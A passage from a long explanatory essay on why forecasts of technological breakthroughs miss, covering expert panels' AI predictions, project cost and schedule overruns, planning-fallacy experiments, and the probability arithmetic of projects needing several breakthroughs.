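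AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, and specialists in Lean confirmed the proof within a day. AI had proved a weaker version six weeks earlier. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026) that he had never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime.

Yet the panel's question is still open. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. Clay requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Clay's president told the BBC the rules came from a "pre-AI era". Clay has not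 decided whether to award the prize.

The panel also asked about 2027. If Clay keeps its rule, the November proof cannot count before late 2028. Mayland had noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027, so he will probably get an almost perfect score even though AI had already solved the problem by then. Someone who correctly foresaw the proof but overlooked the rule and gave 90% would get a terrible score. The 2030 question could still resolve as yes or no, since Clay took seven years from publication to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved.

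The 20% medians are therefore hard to interpret, because some forecasters may have doubted that AI could do the mathematics and others that Clay would act in time. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of these problems. The historical base rate suggested a lower probability, since people had solved only one of the seven problems, which were on average about a century old.

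The panel's other forecasts about mathematics more clearly underestimated the pace of progress. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Todd, who joined the panel that August and forecast 97% for 2030, reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. AI could manage tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours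 and 6 minutes, close to both medians.

The same survey covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and can outperform a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

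The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including that chance would move the date with even odds to roughly 2057, though this combines medians that may come from different people. Both dates are decades later than the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, although that is a different milestone. The panel's misses on nearer questions are reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but they don't show by how much.

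The institute misdescribed one of its early results. It had given panellists short accounts of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each at that point as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

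Critics pointed out that a share of votes is different from a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win the election. Similarly, a panellist might be almost certain that rapid progress would not happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to say it had happened. The institute agreed and changed the text to say that experts expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

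Critics also objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The survey had no slower option. One of the researchers replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, so anyone expecting less could pick the slow scenario. That is true, but a vote for the slow scenario could therefore come from someone who expected almost no progress.

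### The 2025 survey

The research organisation Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. As a group, they expected AI to progress much faster than the experts on the monthly panel did.

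| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
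| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were mostly accurate. The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but this was partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored about 24% on the test. Forecasts made before the announcement were typically far too low and those made afterwards were somewhat too high, so the errors cancelled out.

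Revenue was the biggest surprise. The out-of-date starting figure explains only part of the miss, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew about 4.8 times.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For test scores, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, which is close to good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did. But the 111 people who gave a range for revenue were all forecasting the same number, so their ranges provide much less evidence than forecasts of 111 different numbers would.

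People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. A forecaster can predict next year's scores accurately and still be wrong about how much they matter.

### Why the same people missed in opposite directions

General optimism or pessimism about technology cannot explain these results. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about hydrogen. In the 2025 survey, AI enthusiasts underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

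Forecasters who expect moderate change everywhere will underestimate some changes and overestimate others, because some things change very quickly and others hardly change at all. Todd says he did something like this with AI. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. The faster trend continued. He also underestimated what small gains on a hard test meant, since a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

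The technologies also spread differently. An AI company can raise a test score by training one better model, while carbon capture grows only as fast as people pay for and build the plants. Mayland makes a similar distinction for driverless taxis, whose abilities he says build up quickly but come into use slowly, because companies still have to manufacture cars and satisfy regulators city by city. He expected driverless taxis to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%.

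These misses fit poorly with the theory that technologies arrive late because they need breakthroughs. Engineers already knew how to make hydrogen with renewable electricity and take carbon dioxide out of the air, yet both fell far short of the forecasts. The remaining work was mainly to make both cheaper and build more plants, which can be slow and expensive even when the method is known. In 2022 nobody had shown how to build an AI that could win olympiad gold, yet such an AI arrived well before most entrants expected. An unsolved problem can be solved quickly once a general method starts to work.

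### What short forecasts can show about long ones

The 2022 tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would help them decide whose views of the distant future to trust. It didn't, because accurate and inaccurate entrants gave similar estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Skilled forecasters disagreed about those risks as much as everyone else did, so choosing the best of them would not have settled the argument. This result doesn't show that short-run skill is useless over longer periods.

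Tetlock's study gives some reason to think that skill can last. The nuclear specialists were slightly more accurate than the other forecasters at five years, and their accuracy fell more slowly after that. But a five-year test would have missed most of their ability. At five years they did no better than someone who always answered "no change", because only one of the 42 events in the five-year questions about nuclear weapons had happened. They beat that rule at 10 and 25 years, when there were more changes to predict.

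A tournament lasting one to three years has the same weakness. Most things change little in that time, so forecasters who rarely expect change will score well, even if they would miss a later breakthrough. Short tournaments are more useful for exposing errors about the speed of progress. If AI reaches a level in 2026 that was forecast for 2030, forecasters can revise their expectations for 2040 right away, though they still have to decide whether progress will continue at the same speed.

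AI forecasters do not remove the wait for outcomes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers still need to find out how well this skill carries over to other kinds. About a year earlier, AI did noticeably worse on questions about what would happen if some other event came first. Forecasts for projects that need several breakthroughs often take that form. For example, the chance of a working power station depends on whether somebody first solves the problems inside the reactor.

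The next large group of forecasts from the 2022 tournament can be checked in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

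## Project records and experiments on how people estimate time

Companies and governments keep records of the projects they pay for, including early estimates, final costs and sometimes a list of what was new. These records are more complete than those of old forecasts. Most of the projects were shorter and less ambitious than fusion power, but their records give some idea of how much novelty makes estimates less accurate. Psychologists have also run experiments in which people estimate how long tasks will take when no breakthrough is needed.

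### Chemical plants with untried steps

In the late 1970s the US Department of Energy paid RAND to find out why the estimated cost of synthetic fuel plants kept rising. Companies had built too few of these plants to study, so Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, collected records of 44 broadly similar chemical, oil and mineral plants in the United States and Canada. The records came from 34 companies and covered about 400 items per plant.

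The researchers removed the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and changes in what the plant was meant to produce. Even so, the earliest estimates averaged only 49% of the final cost. Engineers usually expected estimates at that stage to be within about 40% either way. Estimates made after a company had defined the project averaged 78% of the final cost, and those made near the end of the design work averaged 93%.

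The share of a plant's cost spent on commercially untried technology explained, by itself, about 28% of the variation in the estimates' accuracy. The full model explained 83%, but it also included how well the company had defined the project, how complex the plant was, and how much trouble engineers had with impurities. Other things being equal, each additional 10% of the investment that went into untried steps lowered the estimate, as a share of the final cost, by about three percentage points.

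Untried steps had a clearer effect on output. Planners usually assumed that a plant would run at 85% to 95% of its design capacity. In the second six months after start-up, the nine plants with no untried steps averaged 94%, and those with at least one averaged 66%. The number of untried steps explained about 45% of the variation in output. In the full model, each one lowered output by nearly ten percentage points of capacity.

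The number of untried steps predicted a plant's output better than the proportion of steps that were untried. Merrow and colleagues think this is because the steps form a continuous chain, so the failure of any major step can stop the plant. Once the researchers had accounted for the untried steps, the total number of steps made no difference to output, which suggests that proven steps seldom fail. This is fairly direct evidence that projects do worse when they need several new things to work rather than one, and that ordinary complexity is not the reason.

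Poor theory also reduced output. The 15 plants that processed solids averaged 49% of capacity, compared with 84% for those that processed liquids and gases, though both groups had about two untried steps per plant. Engineers could take only 26% of the equations for heat and material flows in the solids plants from earlier plants, compared with 69% for the others. Merrow and colleagues strongly suspected that the theory of how solids behave was also much more primitive than the theory for liquids and gases.

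A new step in a chemical plant is usually much smaller than a breakthrough, since engineers have often already made it work in a laboratory or pilot plant. The sample also included only finished plants, so the study leaves out projects that companies abandoned because they could not solve a problem. The researchers chose the best predictors from a long list and tested them on the same few dozen plants, which makes a model look more accurate than it would be on new plants. They advised companies to refit the equations to their own records.

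### Weapons begun before their technology was ready

The RAND study measured cost and output but not delay. GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) covers delay as well. The auditors examined 23 technologies, 19 from five American weapons programmes and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. They asked managers how ready each technology had been when it entered a product's design.

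The managers answered on a scale of technology readiness levels, which NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory were already using. It runs from 1, when scientists have only observed the basic principles, to 9, when the technology has worked in real missions. GAO illustrates the scale with an aircraft radio:

- **Level 3:** analysis and tests of single elements, such as a circuit, support the idea.
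- **Level 5:** hand-built parts work together, perhaps wired up on a sheet of plywood.
- **Level 6:** a generic model works in a laboratory.
- **Level 7:** something close to the final radio works aboard a substitute aircraft.
- **Level 8:** the finished radio works in the cockpit of the intended aircraft.

The Air Force laboratory considered level 7 an acceptable risk for starting full engineering development. Most of the leading companies that GAO visited waited for level 8.

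| Product | Readiness of key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAT, an anti-tank weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

Four products are too few to prove much, especially since GAO picked the companies for their success. GAO also warned that the Comanche had suffered from changes in scope, funding and pace. Comparing technologies within the Comanche programme avoids some of these problems. The engine and rotor began at level 5 and contributed little to the overruns. The avionics and infrared sensor began at level 3, and about ten years later neither had passed level 5. All four had the same sponsor and unstable budget, so those cannot explain the difference.

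Larger samples show a similar gap in costs. GAO's *Assessments of Selected Major Weapon Programs* (2006) covers 52 programmes. Development costs had grown by an average of 34.9% in those that began with immature technologies and 4.8% in those that began with mature ones. A year later, GAO found growth of 32.3% and 2.6%. The programmes with immature technologies may also have been harder in other ways, so immaturity may not explain the whole gap.

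Ford and Hughes met their dates because they set them after solving the hardest problems, so these results do not mean that they could predict breakthroughs. Ford worked on voice controls for more than ten years before promising them for a particular car. Hughes had demonstrated its solar cell by 1985 but waited until the 1990s to design the HS-702 around it, because the materials and equipment for making the cells were not ready. An official at one company called this approach "moving discovery to the left". Commonwealth Fusion Systems did much the same when it tested its magnets first. A forecast made in 1983 of when cars would obey spoken commands would have been subject to the full uncertainty.

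A project can also run late when most of its technologies are mature. In 1999 GAO praised the Marine Corps' new amphibious vehicle, and four of its five critical technologies were mature near the start. GAO's *The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle Encountered Difficulties in Design Demonstration* (2006) reports that its cost had since grown by 45% and its schedule by 35%, or four years. The Marines had allowed too little time, about three years, to test and correct the design, and faults appeared in the hull electronics, the hydraulics and a flap at the bow. According to GAO's *Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV) Program Faces Cost, Schedule and Performance Risks* (2010), the Pentagon cancelled the vehicle in February 2011 as unaffordable.

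### How badly large projects overrun

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, has spent decades collecting records of large projects. His 2002 paper with Holm and Buhl, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated and actual costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels worth $90 billion. Nearly nine in ten cost more than planners had estimated when the decision to build was made. The average overrun, after inflation, was 28% overall and 45% for railways.

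Average overruns don't show how bad the worst cases are. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner draw on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, of which only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. Overruns of at least 50%, which they count as extreme, occurred in 55% of nuclear power projects, 18% of information technology (IT) projects and 2% of solar power projects. The IT projects with extreme overruns overran by an average of 447%.

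Delays are usually less extreme than cost overruns. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) finds that about a fifth of nuclear projects overran their budgets by more than 200% to 300%, while a fifth overran their schedules by more than 100%.

Extreme overruns make averages unreliable. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) argues that IT overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In part of the range, the curve falls so slowly that it has no average. Any actual list of projects has an average, but that average never settles as the list grows, because one new disaster can outweigh all the earlier projects. A company that has completed 20 IT projects without a disaster may not have done enough projects to see one.

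Most of these projects used known methods. Engineers had been building nuclear power stations since the 1950s, so the overruns on those stations cannot all be due to missing breakthroughs. If a fusion power station takes twice as long to build as its designers expect, some of the delay would probably have happened even if they had solved every scientific problem beforehand.

### Experiments with students and marbles

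The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. The best-known test of it is *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), in which Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible.

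| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Realistic prediction | 33.9 |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished their theses by the date they had called realistic, and on average they took longer than their own worst-case estimate. They underestimated the time even though a thesis needs no scientific breakthrough and they were not competing for funding.

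Further experiments in the same paper suggest why this happens. When students thought aloud while predicting, they talked mostly about their plans and seldom about similar work they had done before. Recalling past assignments did little to improve their predictions. But students who also had to describe how the new assignment might go, based on what had happened before, did not on average underestimate how long it would take. People predicting when somebody else would finish tended to name dates that were too late.

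The same researchers tested calibration in a 1995 study. Students gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. Only 13% finished by the first date, 19% by the second and 45% by the third. The students met their 99% dates less often than a well-calibrated forecaster would meet 50% dates.

Other researchers have found similar underestimates in many settings. *From Origami to Software Development*, a 2012 review of time-prediction studies by Torleif Halkjelsvik and Magne Jørgensen, found that people underestimate more often than they overestimate, but tend to overestimate very short tasks. Most of the evidence concerns work lasting minutes, days or weeks. The students' theses took about 1.6 times as long as predicted, and nobody knows whether that ratio would hold for a thirty-year plan.

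In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel studied how people judge the probability of a chain of events. People could bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of success was 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw. They seem to have started from 90% and reduced it too little.

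She also offered a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% were red. The chance was 52%, but most people preferred the single draw at 50%. This time they seem to have started from the 10% and raised it too little. If people think about technology in the same way, they will overestimate a project's chance of success when every step must work and underestimate it when any one of many routes would be enough.

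The experiment shows the direction of the error better than its size. The chances of winning the bets differed by only two percentage points, so a slight misjudgement could reverse someone's choice. People also knew the chance of each draw, and one draw did not affect the next, whereas an engineer doesn't know the chance of solving each problem or how solving one will affect the others.

### Forecasting from similar projects

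Kahneman and Tversky proposed a remedy that Flyvbjerg later developed into a standard procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, works out how far each one overran, and adjusts the new estimate to match. She does not try to imagine what might go wrong, because the past overruns already include the effects of problems nobody foresaw.

About 80% of past nuclear projects took no more than twice as long as scheduled. A sponsor that wants an 80% chance of meeting the deadline it announces should therefore allow twice the time its engineers estimate. For the same chance of staying within its announced budget, it should allow three to four times the estimated cost.

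Some evidence suggests that the method helps. The student experiment in which people connected past assignments to the new one used a small version of it. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016), Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the full method on records of real projects. The method predicted cost and duration better than the usual alternatives, including computer simulations of the project plan.

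The method worked less well in an early public use, where it raised a cost estimate but not nearly enough. In 2004 the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh expected it to cost £320 million. Consultants compared the line with earlier rail projects and advised allowing £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million, although the city had changed its plans for the route by then.

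The method is weakest for a project without close precedents. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* deals with a mild case of this problem. Few countries have built nuclear waste stores, so the analysts compared their overruns with those of other nuclear projects. The patterns were similar for overruns of up to 300%, and the final reference class combined nuclear projects with mines. This seems sensible because a store is partly a nuclear facility and partly an underground excavation.

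A reference class for fusion power is much harder to find. The builders of ordinary nuclear power stations already knew how to make them work, so their overruns might show how long construction will take after scientists have solved fusion's remaining problems, but not how long solving them will take. Large physics machines would be a closer match, but the list would be short, and if overruns follow a power law, a short list probably lacks the worst cases.

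A forecaster could instead adjust for novelty, as Merrow and colleagues did. Their results suggest that a plant with four untried steps will do worse than one with two. But all their evidence came from chemical plants that companies had managed to build. Applying their equations to a fusion power station would mean assuming the same relationship holds far outside the range they studied.

### Misjudgement, self-interest and ignorance

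A forecast date can be too early because the forecaster honestly misjudged the time needed, because someone benefits from a favourable answer, or because the date depended on facts that nobody could have known. Checking past results can correct misjudgements, and penalties can discourage lying, but neither can provide a discovery that nobody has made yet.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute cost underestimates to self-interest and call them lying. They argue that honest mistakes would produce about as many overestimates as underestimates, and that planners would gradually learn from them. Instead, underestimates were far more common and had not shrunk in 70 years. Promoters who underestimate a project's cost are more likely to get it approved, and by the time the true cost emerges it may be too late to stop.

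The statistics alone do not prove that planners understate costs on purpose. In the student experiments, people with no budget to win also mostly underestimated how long their work would take, even after plenty of experience with deadlines. Selection could produce the same pattern. If a government compares ten honest but uncertain estimates and funds the projects that look cheapest, it will tend to pick those whose costs the planners happened to underestimate.

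Evidence about motives has to come from other sources, such as people who have made the estimates. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) includes a senior consultant's account of how deliberate misrepresentation works in practice. It proposes that honest optimism explains most of the bias in small projects, while political motives dominate in big ones that top managers care about. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) similarly describes optimism as self-deception that matters most when political pressure is low. This view is more plausible than Flyvbjerg's earlier claim that error cannot explain the underestimates at all.

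*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) suggests making the institutions that propose and approve a project share the financial risk, and rewarding planners for realistic estimates. If overruns then shrank on equally difficult projects, that would be good evidence that self-interest had caused part of the earlier overruns.

American weapons programmes offer strong evidence about incentives. GAO's *Employing Best Practices Can Shape Better Weapon System Decisions* (2000) concludes that the system encourages officials to start programmes too early and to understate their cost, duration and risk. The earlier audit partly explains why. Military laboratories usually had only enough money to take a technology to level 5, so a promising technology often had to be included in a weapons programme to get any further. A manager who then asked for another year to finish the technology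 risked losing the programme's funding.

The manager of the Comanche programme worried that the sensors and avionics would not be ready in time and asked to relax the requirements. The officials who set the requirements thought him too risk-averse and told GAO that they would not take no for an answer. The schedule they kept was therefore not the best forecast available. The Navy was more flexible with its Virginia-class submarine. When a new rubber-based system for launching torpedoes failed its endurance tests, the Navy accepted a slightly heavier and costlier system that already worked. But more recently, GAO found that almost half of the programmes on one fast-track route had begun with immature technologies.

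The plants RAND studied are better evidence that ignorance makes estimates too low. Their owners were private companies spending their own money, so they had good reason to want accurate estimates. They distrusted figures from inventors trying to sell them a process, and usually had those figures reworked. Their early estimates still came to about half the final cost, and the error was larger for plants with more untried technology. Self-interest may have contributed, since enthusiasts can be more optimistic while the details are vague, but it does not easily explain why plants with more untried steps also produced less once running.

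Some of this ignorance was avoidable. A company could have learned from earlier plants that untried steps usually cause problems, and that fixing them nearly always adds to the cost, even if nobody could have predicted which impurity would corrode a particular reactor. A forecaster who allowed for the average surprise would still make large errors, but the estimates would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. The consistent underestimates therefore suggest misjudgement or self-interest as well as ignorance.

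Ignorance can explain forecasts that were too late, because someone who does not know how hard a problem is can err in either direction. The usual incentives and planning errors do not explain them, since the vaccine experts surveyed in 2020 were mostly not predicting their own projects, and the superforecasters who underestimated AI had no rival programme to protect. Bar-Hillel's marble experiment suggests that the vaccine experts may instead have underrated the chance of at least one of the many candidates succeeding.

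## The probability of several breakthroughs arriving in time

Suppose a project needs five breakthroughs, and an engineer estimates that each has an 80% chance of being made within 15 years. If the breakthroughs are independent, the chance that all five will be made in that time is about one in three. The engineer may still expect the project to finish on time because each breakthrough is likely, much as people in Bar-Hillel's marble experiment preferred the long chain of likely draws.

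### Five problems in fifteen years

Two problems are independent if solving one doesn't change the chance of solving the other. If a project depends on five independent problems, each with an 80% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all five in time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In about 800 of every 1,000 such projects, people would solve the first problem in time. In about 640 they would also solve the second, and the other three problems would reduce the number to 512, 410 and finally 328. In general, the chance that n independent steps all succeed is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance that one step succeeds.

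To get a date from this, we need to know how each chance grows with time. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of solving an open problem in the next year never changes. If the rate is λ per year, the chance that the problem is still open after t years is e^(−λt). The engineer's estimate leaves a 20% chance that it is still open after 15 years, so λ = ln 5 ÷ 15 = 0.107. That is about a 10% chance of a solution in any one year.

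The chance that the problem has been solved reaches 50% when e^(−λt) = 0.5, so the median wait is ln 2 ÷ λ, or 6.5 years. The average wait, 1 ÷ λ, is longer, at 9.3 years, because a few problems stay open for a very long time.

Now suppose that separate teams work on all five problems at once. The chance that they have solved all five by year t is (1 − e^(−λt))⁵. This reaches one half when each problem has a 0.5^(1/5), or 87%, chance of having been solved, which takes 19 years.

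If each breakthrough has to follow the last, the average total wait for all five is 5 × 9.3, or about 47 years. When breakthroughs come one after another at a steady rate, the number reached by year t follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. The chance of having reached four or fewer by year t is e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24), where x = λt. This chance falls to one half when x is 4.67, so the median total wait is about 43.5 years.

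| | Chance of finishing within 15 years | Median wait | Middle 80% of waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | 80% | 6.5 years | 1 to 21 years |
| Five, pursued at once | 33% | 19 years | 9 to 36 years |
| Five, each following the last | 2.4% | 43.5 years | 23 to 75 years |

If the engineer used the median wait for a single problem as her forecast for the whole project, she would probably be off by more than a decade, even though all five of her estimates were correct.

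As the number of breakthroughs grows, the range gets wider in years but narrower relative to the wait (last column), because good and bad luck on different steps partly cancel out. The late end of the range is about 22 times the early end for one breakthrough, but only about three times for five in sequence. So if forecasters knew the hazard rates and the number of steps, they could date projects that need several breakthroughs with less error, relative to the longer wait, than projects that need one. The big errors must come mostly from not knowing the rates or the number of steps.

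Progress on such a project can also be misleading. When people are working on five open problems at once, the first solution comes five times as fast as it would for one problem, so the average wait for it is 9.3 ÷ 5 years. The later waits average 9.3 ÷ 4, 9.3 ÷ 3, 9.3 ÷ 2 and 9.3 years. The first four solutions therefore take about 12 years on average, and the last takes more than nine. Someone who saw four problems solved in 12 years might reasonably guess that the fifth would take another three.

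### Small errors and short deadlines

Slightly different estimates for each step give very different answers for the whole project.

| Chance of each step | All of five steps | All of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |

Few people could tell whether an unsolved problem has an 80% or a 90% chance of being solved in time. Over ten steps, using 90% for each instead of 80% more than triples the overall probability. If a forecaster's errors are random, some of them cancel, but if the forecaster is slightly too hopeful about every step, the errors compound.

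The result is also sensitive to the deadline. When λt is small, 1 − e^(−λt) is close to λt, so halving the time roughly halves the chance of each step and divides the joint chance of n steps by about 2ⁿ, or 32 for five steps. If five problems each have a 10% chance of being solved within ten years, the chance of solving them all in that time is 1 in 100,000. The chance of solving them all within five years is about 1 in 2.8 million, or about 28 times smaller.

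The effect is weaker when the chances are large. In the engineer's project, halving the time from 15 years to seven and a half cuts the joint chance from 33% to 5%, a factor of about six.

This sensitivity also helps explain why some projects arrive early. Doubling every hazard rate has the same effect as doubling the time available. Each of the engineer's problems would then have a 96% chance of being solved within 15 years, and the chance of solving all five would rise from 33% to 82%. If all five were worked on at the same time, the median wait for the full set would fall from 19 years to nine and a half. A forecaster who failed to foresee a general speed-up in research could therefore be as wrong as one who overlooked several difficult steps.

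### Steps that succeed or fail together

Real problems are seldom independent, because the same things make many of them easier or harder. Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether she is in an easy world, where every step has a 95% chance, or a hard one, where every step has a 65% chance. She thinks the two are equally likely, so each step still has an 80% chance overall. The chance that all five succeed is 0.95⁵ = 77% in the easy world and 0.65⁵ = 12% in the hard one. The average is 44%, compared with 33% if the steps were independent.

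A forecaster can get the same answer by multiplying conditional probabilities. The first step has an 80% chance. If it succeeds, the easy world becomes more likely, so the second step's chance rises to 83%. If each step succeeds in turn, the chances of the remaining three are 85%, 88% and 90%. Multiplying the five numbers gives 44%. Using 80% for every step ignores the evidence from earlier successes.

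Traders reacted in this way when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes a report that real-money markets then gave more than a 50% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. P versus NP, another famous problem, is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks the jump was an overreaction, but that 5% had been too low.

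Shared causes also make the date harder to predict. If people pursue all five steps at once, the median wait is about 10 years in the easy world and 29 in the hard one. The engineer has to allow for both, so her forecast could be many years too early or too late. A general method that speeds up work on many problems, as AI may be doing, could move a whole field from the hard world to something close to the easy one.

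Steps can also work against one another, as they did in the nuclear aircraft. Each of the engineer's five steps has a 20% chance of failing. If no two ever failed together, the chance that one of them fails would be 5 × 20% = 100%, and the project could never succeed. If they always failed together, the project would succeed 80% of the time. Five estimates of 80% are therefore consistent with any chance from 0% to 80% that all five steps succeed, and to narrow that range the forecaster has to know how the steps are connected.

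### More than one way to solve a problem

The calculation is different for parallel routes, because only one of them has to work. If two independent routes each have an 80% chance of working, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the chance that at least one works is 96%. In general, the chance that at least one independent route works is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ), where each q is the chance that one route works. If the routes have constant hazard rates, the rates add, so a second, equally good route has the same effect as doubling the speed of work on the first.

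A second route to each of the five breakthroughs would raise the engineer's chance from 33% to 82%, but only if any solution to one problem works with any solution to the others. Suppose instead that two companies each try to build a complete machine, and neither can use the other's parts. Each has a 33% chance, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67², or 55%.

Some routes to the atomic bomb were interchangeable, since the gun design could use uranium from any of the separation methods. The nuclear aircraft's two cycles were closer to two separate machines, so having both probably raised the chance of success by less.

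Trying several routes to a breakthrough helps less when they can all fail for the same reason. If ten experimental vaccines each have a 10% chance of working, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But suppose all ten can work only if the same hypothesis about immunity is true. If that hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, and each vaccine has a 50% chance of working if it is, each vaccine still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 20%. Adding a hundred more vaccines that depend on the same hypothesis would barely raise it. The many failed HIV vaccines may have had a shared dependence of this kind.

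The same dependence that makes a chain of steps more likely to succeed makes it less likely that at least one of several alternatives will work. A forecaster who assumes independence everywhere will therefore tend to underestimate the chances of projects whose steps share a cause, and overestimate the chances of projects whose backup plans share a weakness.

### Steps nobody has listed

The engineer can include only the steps she knows about in her calculation. If the project turns out to need two more breakthroughs, each with an 80% chance, the chance of finishing within 15 years falls from 33% to 0.8⁷, or 21%. She can allow for extra steps without knowing what they are. If she thinks that zero, one, two, three and four extra steps are equally likely, she should multiply her 33% by the average of 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, which is 0.67, to get 22%.

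Extra problems cause much longer delays when engineers discover them late. If teams start on all seven problems at once, the median wait is 22 years, compared with 19 for five problems. But engineers often find a problem only after solving the ones before it. If the sixth problem appears only after they solve the first five, and the seventh only after they solve the sixth, each adds its full average wait of 9.3 years. The average for the whole project rises from 21 years with five problems to 40 with seven.

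A forecaster can also list too many steps, which makes the estimated chance too low. If one of the engineer's five steps turns out to be unnecessary, the joint chance rises to 41%, and if three do, it rises to 64%. Someone forecasting AI by listing every human skill as a separate breakthrough would have included many unnecessary steps.

### Why the date keeps moving back

Under a constant hazard rate λ, the expected remaining wait for a breakthrough doesn't shrink as time passes. If s years have already passed without one, the chance of waiting at least another t years is e^(−λ(s+t)) ÷ e^(−λs) = e^(−λt), which doesn't depend on s. Tritium decays this way, so a tritium atom that has lasted fifty years still has about even odds of lasting another twelve. If research worked the same way, a forecaster could truthfully say every year that a breakthrough was expected in ten years.

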